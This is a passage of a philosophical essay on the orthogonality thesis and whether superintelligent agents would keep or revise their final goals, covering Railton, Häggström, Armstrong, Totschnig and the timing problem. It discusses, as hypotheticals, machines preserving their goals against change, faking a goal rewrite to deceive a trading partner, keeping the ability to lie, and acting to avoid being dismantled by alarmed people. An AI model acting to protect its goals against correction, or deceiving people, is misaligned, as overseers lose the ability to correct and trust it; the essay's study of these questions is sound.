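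The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggested a different connection between intelligence and ethics. As Dung reports it, Railton hypothesizes that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to the rest of the world depend on each other. He points to psychopaths, whose moral failings seem to go with certain cognitive deficits. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to remove a system's moral responsiveness without damaging its ability to solve problems.

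Railton doesn't say that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis taken literally. But if he is right, paperclip maximisers are much less likely, and the case for worrying about them is much weaker.

People who argue for or against a link between intelligence and morality often point to famous scientists. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists scientists of every moral type, from Darwin and Einstein to the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. Neither list is good evidence. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice about opposing the regime. There are also enough famous scientists to find examples of almost any relationship.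 Psychopathy is more relevant, but it is also a fact about human brains, where one abnormality may affect several abilities at once.

Dung gives Railton the same answer he gives Müller and Cannon, that moral ability doesn't supply a motive. It works less well against Railton, who writes about becoming "appropriately responsive" to ethically relevant features, because being responsive might include caring. Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that certain problem-solving abilities require certain final goals. If Railton means that a system has to come to care about others in order to learn well, he is proposing such a requirement. Dung's distinction between ability and motive doesn't refute it, though evidence about psychopaths doesn't establish it for machines.

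### From moral truth to moral motivation

A superintelligence that understood morality perfectly and ignored it would be harder to imagine if moral judgements were motivating in themselves. Häggström formulated an argument along these lines in 2018, which Dung sets out roughly as follows:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. This is moral realism.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
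3. Whoever sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

(Moral internalism is about what moral judgements do to the person who makes them. It is a different view from Williams's, which says that reasons depend on existing motivations.)

Häggström is sceptical about moral realism, and calls the combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". But he accepts that if the premises are all true, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. Even then, the outcome might not be good for people. He cites Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that discovers that only pleasure matters, and might then turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

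The premises have a fair amount of support among philosophers who work on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Dung gives figures for this group from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers.

| Question | For | Against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

"For" and "against" include people who only lean that way. It is tempting to multiply 65% by 41% and conclude that there is a 27% chance that both views are true. But this would give the right share even of *people* who hold both views only if holding one made no difference to holding the other, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. If a share $r$ of people accept realism and a share $i$ accept internalism, the share $b$ who accept both can be anywhere in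 the range

$$r + i - 1 \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(r, i).$$

Assuming the same people answered both questions, $b$ could be as low as 7% or as high as 41%.

Even the correct share would measure how many philosophers hold these views, not how likely the views are to be true. The survey also had no question on whether moral truths are knowable. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override moral ones. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way, so these weaker views don't support the argument.

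Dung's main objection is that even if strong internalism is true, it doesn't rule out a superintelligence that kills people. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent advice and be completely unmoved by it, but they deny that she *sincerely judges* that she ought to do anything. She may use the word "ought" only to report what other people call right. Similarly, if a superintelligence announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist could say that it had never made a genuine moral judgement.

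This objection is strong because it shows that internalism alone gives us no reason to expect the judgement and the motivation to appear at all. A realist could reply that the professor is missing something. Perhaps nobody fully grasps that agony is bad without being moved to prevent it, and a superintelligence would grasp everything. But that is a further claim about understanding, and an internalist need not accept it. It also seems to be the claim that most needs defending, since the machine could apparently predict everything that agony does to people without being moved.

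*Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, quotes the philosopher John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's own replies. Even if some beliefs are motivating, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. A machine might also be extremely good at getting what it wants without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or it might have nothing that works like a human belief or desire.

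Danaher expects a committed realist to reject the first reply by arguing that moral beliefs would be stronger than any competing desire. He finds it harder to dismiss the possibility that a machine might lack those beliefs, because true beliefs about ethics may be of little use to a machine that wants something else. A machine without them would fit Bostrom's definition of intelligence well, but not the idea of a superintelligence that beats humans in virtually every domain. The suggestion that a machine might have no desires avoids the objection, but makes it unclear what it would mean for the machine to have a final goal.

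Müller and Cannon consider another defense of the orthogonality thesis, that no goal is better than any other and so reflection has nothing to discover. They object that people who warn about extinction could then call it bad only by their own standards, and could have no real discussion with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, saying that he doubts moral realism yet argues about ethics almost every day. The thesis could also be true even if some goals are better than others, since a machine could know that its goal was objectively bad and still pursue it.

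### Building a superintelligence with a bad goal

Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis by drawing out a consequence of denying it. If all superintelligences designed by humans would converge on a small set of goals, then engineers who wanted one to pursue some other goal would always fail, even if they knew about the convergence and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. He also suspects that convergence sounds plausible mainly because of how it is worded. The claim that "all rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable, but it sounds absurd when reworded as "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task."

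His best argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world. A human-level AI that wants paperclips could ask an attached Oracle what would happen if it took various actions, then pick the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. So anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must think that either the Oracle or the combination is impossible, which is strange, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions somehow.

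The Oracle could know everything about ethics, and that would make no difference if nobody asked it. Müller and Cannon might reply that the human-level AI could reflect on its goal, as people do. But a very simple program could do that AI's job by counting the paperclips in each future the Oracle describes, and the program wouldn't be intelligent enough to reflect on anything.

This brings back Petersen's problem, since someone would have to tell the program what to count. The design seems possible in principle if the goal is easy to measure, as it would be with an exact description of a paperclip. For a complicated goal such as justice, the program would have to ask the Oracle what the goal meant, and part of the combined system would then be interpreting the system's own goal. Armstrong's argument is therefore most convincing for the simple, pointless goals that people worry about. It also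 assumes that an Oracle could become superintelligent without having final goals of its own, which someone who shares Railton's suspicion might deny.

Armstrong also suggested to Häggström a way to picture the possibilities between the extremes, in which an AI's final goal moves through the space of possible goals as the AI revises it. The goal could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the goal that morality prescribes if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, some much better for people than others. Designers would then want to make sure that a machine started close enough to a good one.

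A machine's goals might also never settle, or might settle on something nobody chose. In a 2024 paper, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that general intelligence threatens any attempt to give a machine our values. In *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with both philosophers, Blackman summarises their view that creating an artificial general intelligence means giving it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it. Tubert and Tiehen agree with Müller and Cannon that a sufficiently intelligent machine could judge its own goals, but conclude that aligning it with human values is impossible.

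That conclusion seems too strong. People are free to reject the values their parents taught them, but many keep them. Being able to reject a value doesn't make it likely that one will, and a machine that cared about people might reflect on this and decide to go on caring. But Tubert and Tiehen are right that a capacity to choose values could lead away from good ones as well as towards them. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) similarly argues that a machine that chose for itself to follow moral standards would not be guaranteed to share our values. Anyone who expects a paperclip maximiser to abandon its goal after reflection therefore needs to explain why a kind machine wouldn't also abandon its kindness.

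## Whether an agent has reason to keep its final goal

There is a simple argument that neither a kind machine nor a paperclip maximiser would abandon its goal. An agent deciding whether to change its goal still has the old one, and by that standard, changing is usually a mistake. Häggström relies on this reasoning in his reply to Müller and Cannon. The argument is valid when stated mathematically, but it applies to fewer kinds of agents than people tend to assume.

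### Paperclips or stamps

Suppose an agent has a utility function $U_0$ and always takes the act $a$ with the highest expected score, $\mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid a]$. Nadia could have used the same rule to think about having a child, but here one of the available acts is to replace $U_0$ with a different function, $U_1$. The agent scores this act with $U_0$ too, because it chooses with $U_0$ until the replacement happens.

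Let $U_0$ be the number of paperclips and $U_1$ the number of stamps, and suppose the machine predicts the following:

| Act | Paperclips made | Stamps made |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the stamp goal | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |

Keeping the goal scores a million and switching scores a thousand, so the machine keeps its goal. The five million stamps count for nothing. They would delight a stamp maximiser, but no stamp maximiser exists yet to make the choice. In general, the machine will change its goal only if

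$$\mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid \text{switch}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid \text{keep}],$$

and if the two sides are equal it has no preference.

The argument also applies to goals other than making paperclips, so a machine that cared about people would have just as much reason to go on caring. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this "the finality argument" and notes that it inspires both fear of machines with absurd goals and hope for machines with good ones.

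The machine also doesn't need to value staying the same in other ways. If a faster machine with the same goal could make two million paperclips from the same metal, the slower one should hand over the metal. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself and change bodies, preserving its goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival.

### What the argument assumes

The machine needs foresight. It has to recognise which acts would change its goal and predict what would happen afterwards. Suppose it is considering an upgrade that would raise its output to 1,200,000 paperclips but has some probability $q$ of turning it into a stamp maximiser. It should install the upgrade if

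$$(1-q)\times 1{,}200{,}000 + q \times 1{,}000 > 1{,}000{,}000,$$

which is true whenever $q$ is below about 17%. So even an ideal maximiser would gamble with its goal if the odds were good enough. If it wrongly believed that $q$ was zero, it could lose its goal without ever having meant to risk it.

The machine must also judge the future by its present goal. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$, and $U_t$ for the goal the machine has at that time. The argument is about a machine that maximises

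$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[U_0(s_t) \mid a].$$

A machine could instead maximise

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[U_t(s_t) \mid a],$$

which scores each moment by whatever goal it has at that moment. This machine would see five million stamps as better than a million paperclips, and would switch. It would do better still by adopting a goal that any outcome satisfies perfectly. A third kind of machine might care only about the paperclips it makes today. If it would make ten today whether or not its goal changes overnight, it has no reason to prefer keeping the goal.

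All three machines could be excellent planners by their own standards. It is natural to design an agent that is supposed to get something done so that it evaluates the future by its present goals, but an agent doesn't have to work this way to be intelligent.

The argument also assumes that $U_0$ gives a definite score to every outcome, whatever the machine later learns about the world. This assumption is more problematic than it first seems.

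### When changing a goal serves the goal

The inequality allows an agent to change its goal when doing so produces more of what it currently wants. Bostrom gives several reasons this might happen. Other people may have preferences about the agent's goals, and the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate them. It may already want to be an agent motivated by compassion. It may also save resources by deleting part of its goal. If a clause about gold paperclips takes up ten paperclips' worth of memory and has a one in a million chance of saving a thousand paperclips, the machine should delete it.

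Häggström gives a more dramatic example in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A far more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the stronger AI will make $10^{17}$ paperclips and maintain them in a heap the size of a mountain. The machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

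The machine would have to trust the promise, since after the change it would no longer care about enforcing it. But it wouldn't need much trust. Even if refusing somehow let it escape and make a million paperclips, accepting would be better as long as the chance of getting the heap was above one in a hundred billion.

Häggström notes that the example works on both classical decision theories: causal decision theory, in which agents weigh what their acts would cause, and evidential decision theory, in which they weigh what their acts are evidence for. The example seems to fail on functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly to protect agents from blackmail. Roughly, an agent using this theory considers how its way of deciding affects others who can predict it. If the stronger AI threatens only machines that would give in, a machine that would refuse is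 never threatened.

### A promise that Alice can believe

Threats aren't necessary. Goal changes can also make trust possible, as Everitt, Lea and Hutter note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) with the case of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which a machine promises to reward a woman named Alice if she is nice to it. They give no payoffs, but these will do as an illustration:

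| What happens | Paperclips for the machine | Dollars for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is mean | 100 | 10 |
| Alice is nice and gets no reward | 1,000 | 0 |
| Alice is nice and gets the reward | 900 | 50 |

Once Alice has been nice, the machine does better by keeping the reward, because it then gets 1,000 paperclips instead of 900. Alice can work this out beforehand. She expects nothing for being nice and ten dollars for being mean, so she is mean, and the machine gets only 100 paperclips.

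Now suppose the machine visibly rewrites its goal, so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 500 paperclips. If Alice is nice, cheating her now scores 500 and rewarding her scores 900. Alice sees that the machine will pay, so she is nice and gets her fifty dollars. The machine ends up with 900 paperclips instead of 100, so the rewrite served its original goal.

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal. If Alice couldn't see the rewrite, she would have no reason to be nice. The machine would do best by faking the rewrite, which would get it 1,000 paperclips, so Alice should want evidence that is hard to forge. She might also worry that the machine has hidden a virus in its code that will later restore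 the old goal. If the rewrite is genuine, the new machine will share her worry and look for the virus itself.

A reputation for honesty could serve some of the same purpose if the two played repeatedly. But Miller and colleagues point out that a machine able to rewrite itself has less reason to protect its reputation. It could cheat Alice now and make itself trustworthy later, when it needs someone else's help.

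The machine wouldn't always want to make itself honest either. In another of their examples, it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. Suppose the machine loses 100 paperclips if the castle falls and $r$ if the attacker raids the fields. If everyone knows that the machine can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The machine then loses the castle half the time, an average loss of 50 paperclips. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and raids the fields, so the machine loses $r$. It should therefore keep its ability to lie if $r$ is below 50.

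Agents can adopt very odd goals for such reasons. A negotiator dividing a $100 prize might do well to become an agent that can't stand getting less than $80, though if it meets another agent like itself, both get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies will make lots of them out of spite.

### How sensible changes can add up to a disaster

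An agent can approve of every change to its goal and still end up working against what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make sure that each can trust the other, both adopt the goal

$$U_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{paperclips}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{thumbtacks}).$$

They then unexpectedly meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 1,000 of each, while joining the other AI would lead to 10,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips.

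| Choice | Score by $U_1$ | Score by the original paperclip goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Join | 5,000 | 0 |

By its current goal, the former paperclip maximiser should join, so it agrees to hate paperclips.

The agent could have prevented this by adding a condition to the first rewrite that it will never change its goal again unless the change also serves the original goal better. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have less reason to trust it as an ally. So the argument for goal preservation supports each decision separately, and it protects the original goal over the long run only if the agent can foresee the later decisions and commit itself in advance.

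### Is this reasoning about ends?

All the reasoning in these examples is about means. Häggström stresses that in his own example, the machine thinks only about how to get the most paperclips until the moment it abandons that goal.

Even so, the machine has a new final end after the bargain, because it now wants to preserve ecosystems for their own sake. If someone later melted the mountain of paperclips, it would have no reason to go back to its old goal. This is much like Schmidtz's account of Kate, who chose surgery because she wanted a career and came to care about surgery itself. But Kate considered what surgery was like, whereas the paperclip maximiser would have adopted any goal the stronger AI named if it got enough paperclips in return.

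So reasoning can change the final end even of an ideal utility maximiser, and we don't need to assume a hidden deeper goal to explain the change. But the machine never judges that its new end is more worth having than the old one. The new end depends on who the machine happens to be dealing with, so this gives little support to the hope that intelligence leads to better goals.

### When the world turns out to be different

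Totschnig thinks the finality argument fails because it treats an agent's beliefs and its final goal as entirely separate. An agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so if that picture changes, its understanding of the goal may change too.

Petersen made an exception for goals stated in exact technical terms, such as a paperclip's alloy and dimensions. Totschnig doesn't think the exception is needed. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and these terms depend on physical theories that might be wrong. To pursue a goal stated in terms of "phlogiston" or "vital force", we would have to decide whether to follow what its writers meant at the time or what they would have meant if they had known what we know. He compares this to the long debate about how to interpret a political constitution.

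This is a good point about goals that depend heavily on a theory, but it seems weaker for a goal like making paperclips. A better theory usually has to agree with the old one about ordinary objects, because the old one was mostly right about them. Similarly, when physicists redefined the metre in 1983, they kept its length practically the same, so existing measurements of ordinary objects still held.

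Peter de Blanc discussed this kind of problem in a 2011 paper on what he called ontological crises, in which the terms of an agent's goal no longer fit its new model of the world. Bostrom cites the paper for the idea that an agent might then translate its old goal into the new model. If $\tau$ is a rule that matches each state $s'$ in the new model with a state in the old one, the translated goal is

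$$U_1(s') = U_0(\tau(s')).$$

The difficulty is choosing $\tau$. Suppose a machine wants the sea to contain as many fish as possible, and its model of the world counts whales as fish. It then learns that whales are not fish, and must choose between a sea with 90 fish and no whales and a sea with 50 fish and 60 whales. It should prefer the second sea, by 110 to 90, if it still counts everything it used to call a fish, but the first, by 90 to 50, if it counts only real fish.

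The machine can't choose a translation by comparing how many fish each would lead to, because it first has to determine what counts as a fish. The argument for goal preservation therefore doesn't help it choose, and it has to use some other standard, such as simplicity or what its designers meant. Choosing this way is closer to reasoning about ends than Häggström's bargain is, and it resembles Nadia working out what she meant by a concert career.

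Some goals may have no good translation when an agent's beliefs about the world change. Miller and colleagues mention a machine whose goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven, and which then concludes that heaven does not exist. Every action now has zero value by the machine's own standard, including replacing the goal, so it has no reason to keep its goal or to adopt a better one. If it still assigns heaven a tiny probability, that probability will determine everything it does.

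A defender of the finality argument can say that in all these cases the goal stays the same and only the machine's understanding of it changes. Totschnig replies that if nobody can predict how a machine will come to interpret its goal, then for practical purposes the machine is deciding what its goal will be. He is right that this matters to anyone who hopes to control the machine, but the fish-counting machine never evaluates whether fish are worth having.

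### Whether a machine would ask for a justification

Totschnig also has a more ambitious argument. He thinks a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its force from some value it is supposed to serve, and that without such a value a goal is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid. He concludes that the fear of a paperclip maximiser and the hope of controlling a machine with such an understanding are both unfounded.

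Totschnig calls this argument "incontrovertible", but it seems open to a Humean reply. If a goal needs a value to support it, one can ask what supports the value, and if some value needs no support, perhaps a final goal doesn't either. Totschnig can answer that values are the right place to stop because they are what make goals worth pursuing. But Dung's reply about moral understanding still applies, since the machine might understand this idea perfectly and not be moved by it.

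Dennis (2020), a computer scientist, comments on Totschnig's paper in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a completely rigid idea of a paperclip, but she isn't convinced that this means no such machine could exist.

Dennis considers what Totschnig's "values" might be inside a computer. One possibility is a hierarchy of goals, with serving humanity above making paperclips. When the machine judges that there are enough paperclips, it makes something else that serves the higher goal. This machine would be flexible and look autonomous to most people, but its top goal would never change. Another possibility is a set of rules that limit what the machine may do to achieve its goal, such as a program that can veto the targets an autonomous weapon selects. Researchers have proposed systems of this kind, but in them values mostly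 constrain goals and don't generate new ones.

She also notes that Totschnig's conclusion about control depends on where the values come from. If a machine discovers its values, its makers can't be sure what those values will be. But if its makers can specify the right values and build them in permanently, the machine might still be reliably friendly even if it changes its goals.

### The timing problem

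Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a different objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, even if the agent has a clear and stable understanding of it. They call instrumental rationality "means-rationality" and distinguish it from "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who predict that machines with all sorts of goals would protect those goals rely only on means-rationality.

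Suppose the paperclip machine spends Monday making paperclips as well as it can. At midnight it drops that goal, and on Tuesday it makes stamps. It does nothing on Tuesday to produce paperclips, but by then it no longer has the goal of making them. It is therefore hard to find a time when the machine had a goal and failed to take the means to it.

The argument fits well with the "wide-scope" version of the instrumental requirement, $O(E \rightarrow M)$, which the would-be murderer could satisfy by giving up the murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to stop violating this requirement: intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. But it also raises the objection that these don't seem equally rational, since giving up a well-supported belief just to avoid taking the means looks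 worse than the other two. So complying with the requirement may not be enough to make a change of mind reasonable.

An obvious reply is that the machine makes its mistake on Monday. When it decides to drop its goal, it still wants paperclips, and it knows it won't make most of them unless it keeps the goal. So it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has at that moment. Similarly, someone who wants to run a marathon next month makes a mistake today if they throw away their only running shoes.

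A defender of the timing problem can reply that the runner will still want to run the marathon next month, while the machine won't want paperclips on Tuesday, so it will never fail at a goal it still has. But this assumes that means-rationality is about avoiding such failures. The critic thinks it is about taking the means to what one wants now, whenever the results arrive. This seems closer to how we usually judge people. If a man who wants his house to stand for a century removes its foundations because he will be dead when it falls, he has made a poor choice of means.

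Much of this disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. We want some things only on the condition that we still want them later. A hungry man wants dinner only as long as he is hungry, so he usually wouldn't mind if his hunger went away. But a mother would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her child's safety, because she wants the child to be safe whether or not she still cares. The timing problem looks convincing for goals like hunger but not for goals like the mother's. The function $U_0$ in the expected-utility argument is like the mother's desire, since it counts the paperclips made after the machine has stopped wanting them.

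Southan and colleagues could accept this and say that instrumental rationality doesn't require goals to be like the mother's. That seems right, so a machine that has a final goal and is good at choosing means still might not protect that goal.

### Not required, but perhaps still to be expected

Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal is a different question from whether the agent is likely to keep it. A chess program that always plays the move with the highest score won't give away its queen for nothing. We can predict this from how the program works, without settling whether a norm of reason forbids giving away queens. Similarly, a machine that chooses its actions by their effect on the total number of paperclips will keep its goal in the stamp example, even if the alternative is rationally permissible.

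The timing problem weakens predictions about a machine more when we know only that it is instrumentally rational. Bostrom hoped to say something about superintelligent agents without knowing their final goals or how they work. If instrumental rationality allows these agents to drop a goal as well as keep it, anyone who predicts that they will keep it needs another reason. One possible reason is that engineers want machines that can finish long projects, and a machine that casually drops its goals would be bad at this. This may well be true, but it depends on what people will build, so it needs evidence about that.

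### Agents that are not built this way

Economists can prove that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, it chooses as though it were maximising some utility function. It is tempting to conclude that every sufficiently rational agent has a $U_0$ to protect. But the theorem describes an agent's preferences at one time. An agent could have perfectly consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Tuesday. Its Monday preferences might also be indifferent to what happened after midnight. The proof also takes the agent's desires as given, so it can't show which desires are common among possible agents. (The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to study instrumental convergence among agents with randomly selected desires.)

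Dennis doubts that any real machine will be a pure maximiser. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself, so every machine will sometimes misjudge the effects of its acts. A machine that would never knowingly change its goal might therefore change it by accident. This limits the prediction that agents will keep their final goals, but such an accident, like a memory fault, would not be a case of reasoning about ends.

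She also describes machines that would change their goals deliberately, because they use a different decision rule. A machine with little time or memory might accept the first act that is good enough. If "good enough" means at least 1,000 paperclips, keeping the goal and switching to stamps both meet that standard, and the machine might choose either.

A very cautious machine might even prefer to switch. Suppose that keeping the paperclip goal has a 1% chance of alarming people, who would then dismantle the machine before it made anything. Keeping the goal still has an expected yield of 990,000 paperclips, so a machine that maximised expected paperclips would keep it. A machine that compared only the worst outcomes would become a stamp maximiser, because it could end up with zero paperclips if it kept the goal but would get at least 1,000 if it switched.

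These machines can also be described as maximising a more complicated function. A machine that wants only 1,000 paperclips, for instance, maximises the smaller of 1,000 and the number made. The mathematics still holds under this description, but once the machine has made 1,000 paperclips it loses nothing by switching goals, so the argument no longer gives it a reason to keep its current one. How hard an agent will work to protect its goal depends on how much it still wants to achieve.

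People resemble the maximiser in some respects. Most parents would refuse a pill that would make them stop caring about their children, because they care about them now. Yet Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what those goals are. An agent can't calculate that a change would be bad for its goal without a fairly clear idea of what the goal is.

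## Survival as the ultimate goal, and as a means to almost any goal

On the survival view, even people who let their other goals drift have one goal that never changes, which is to survive or leave descendants. The view tends to run together three claims:

- Natural selection explains why living things have the goals they have.
- Survival, or fitness, is the goal that living things really have.
- Survival is the goal they ought to have.

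There is very strong evidence that natural selection shaped what animals want, but it doesn't settle whether animals want fitness itself or whether anyone should want it.

Survival also differs from fitness. A giant Pacific octopus dies soon after reproducing, so one that put its own survival first would do better not to breed.

### Stand-ins for natural selection

Heylighen traces values to the fact that living things constantly rebuild themselves. An organism takes in food, turns it into its own parts and gets rid of waste. If this process stops, the organism dies, so things are good or bad for it depending on whether they help or threaten the process. Even a single cell has a membrane that lets in food and keeps out toxins. A bacterium that senses less and less food as it swims changes direction until it senses more.

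He explains how this works in animals using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of "vicarious selectors", inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by ruling out a bad move before it can kill the animal. Pain, for example, makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush before the thorns do serious harm. An animal that can see the bush and imagine the pain doesn't have to touch it. Campbell described a hierarchy of these mechanisms, in which the more recently evolved ones usually deal with more abstract and distant dangers. In people, they include feelings, beliefs and social norms.

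Heylighen stresses that these mechanisms never combine into a single score. Hungry people eat without restraint, then remember that they want to lose weight once they are less hungry. The mechanisms are also fallible, since a sweet fruit can be poisonous. So although he describes fitness as the value behind all of them, an animal could have every mechanism on his list without wanting fitness.

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that any agent has only one "super goal", which is to exist in a competitive world. An apple tree makes juicy apples because people then look after it, which helps its genes persist. The chess computer Deep Blue played as well as it could because its makers would have turned it off if it had played badly. He thinks people's other purposes, including moral ones, are an illusion that helped their ancestors have grandchildren.

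In *There is only one goal or drive*, Freestone defends a similar view with a more detailed example. The Hawaiian bobtail squid has an organ full of glowing bacteria, whose light hides its silhouette from predators swimming below. The bacteria get sugar in return, but glowing in open water would expose them to predators. Each bacterium releases a little of a signalling substance and starts to glow only when it detects a lot of it, which happens when the bacteria are crowded together inside the squid. The behaviour looks purposeful, though no bacterium understands what it is doing.

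Freestone accepts this, and thinks all goals are, strictly speaking, illusory. He says only that if anything deserves to be called a goal, self-perpetuation does, because whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear. He admits that this is a tautology. It is true of toasters and mountains as well as squid, so we can't infer from it what any particular agent wants.

### Two meanings of "ultimate"

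Biologists distinguish the proximate causes of a behaviour from its ultimate causes. A proximate explanation of why a bird flies south in autumn is that shorter days change its hormones and make it restless. An ultimate explanation is that birds that flew south left more offspring than birds that stayed. Both can be true, because the first explains what happens inside the bird and the second explains why birds like it exist.

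Fitness is the ultimate explanation of many desires in the sense that it is their remote cause, whereas an ultimate goal is a final end. The survival view gets some of its plausibility from the ambiguity between these two senses of "ultimate". A desire need not be for the thing that caused it. Nadia might love Bach because her teacher did, without playing Bach to please her teacher.

Contraception is a good test of whether people want fitness itself, because it lets them satisfy a desire that evolved to promote fitness without having children. If people wanted sex only as a means to having children, they would lose interest once they knew that no children would result, but many people who use contraception remain interested. Similarly, most men show no interest in donating sperm, although a man who wanted fitness above all would be eager to do it, since he could have dozens of children without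 raising any of them.

When a commenter raised the example of sex without offspring, Freestone replied that humans would start to disappear if enough people did this. That is true, but a prediction about population size doesn't show that people who use contraception secretly want children.

Self-sacrifice is a harder case, because evolutionary theory can explain a good deal of it. According to the theory of kin selection, a gene that leads an animal to help its relatives can spread even if helping is costly, because the relatives are likely to carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that such a gene spreads when

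$$rB > C,$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper in offspring, $B$ is the benefit to the relative, and $r$ measures how closely they are related. For full siblings, $r$ is one half. If a woman gives up two children she would otherwise have had, and her sister has five more as a result, then $rB$ is 2.5 and $C$ is 2, so the gene spreads.

Dying for one's family can serve fitness very well, so a defender of the survival view can answer anyone who says that self-sacrifice can't. Berglas gives this answer and adds that people help their children, family, tribe and community, in that order.

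However, Hamilton's rule explains why people came to love their siblings, and people can love them without applying the rule. Suppose the woman learns that her sister was adopted, so $r$ is about zero. She will probably go on loving her sister. If she had loved her only as a means to spreading her own genes, she should have stopped when she heard the news.

Kin selection also doesn't explain why anyone would die for strangers. Defenders can reply that human desires evolved in a different environment. Our ancestors probably lived in small groups, where the person in danger was often a relative or someone who might return the favour. They also had no reliable contraception, so a desire for sex was usually enough to produce children. This would explain why the same desires sometimes reduce fitness today.

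This is a good explanation, but it counts against the idea that people want fitness. An agent that wanted fitness would change its behaviour when it learned that its environment had changed, just as someone who wants to get to work takes another road when the usual one is closed. People who understand evolution still use contraception. They seem to want sex, love and sweet food, which used to go together with fitness more reliably than they do now.

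When a commenter mentions suicide, celibacy and sacrifice for strangers, Berglas also answers that these behaviours are rare. Their rarity supports the claim that selection shaped what people want. But a single monk who knowingly gives up having children for God refutes the claim that every agent's ultimate goal is to pass on its genes. Someone could reply that the monk wants to survive in heaven, or that his order survives him. As the commenter points out, if "survival" covers having children, going to heaven and stocking a bunker with guns, we learn very little about how an AI will treat people from knowing that it wants to survive.

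### Needing life in order to value anything

In her essay "The Objectivist Ethics", the novelist Ayn Rand argues, without relying on natural selection, that life is the value people ought to put first. She says that only living things face a choice between existing and not existing, and that nothing could be good or bad for them if they didn't. To illustrate this, she imagines a robot that nothing can damage or change. It would have nothing to gain or lose, so it could have no values. She concludes that an organism's own life is its ultimate value and the standard for judging its other values. For humans, she means a life that suits a rational creature, not just staying alive for as long as possible.

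In "On the Randian Argument" (1971), the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this doesn't follow. Someone has to be alive to have any values, but that doesn't make life itself a value, let alone the highest one. Likewise, a firefighter can't put out a fire unless there is one, but she doesn't value fires. Nadia can't play the violin without breathing, which gives her a reason to breathe, but she doesn't play in order to keep breathing.

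Rand's robot example doesn't settle the matter either. The robot might have nothing to fear for itself and still care whether a forest burns down. If Rand insists that this wouldn't count as valuing, she seems to assume what she set out to show, that values must concern the life of whoever has them.

In a later essay, Rand treats the choice to live as the basic one, and says that ethics sets out what people must do if they choose to live. This avoids Nozick's objection, but only by making the requirements depend on wanting to live. A Humean could accept this. Her argument gives no reason to live to someone who would rather die to save a friend.

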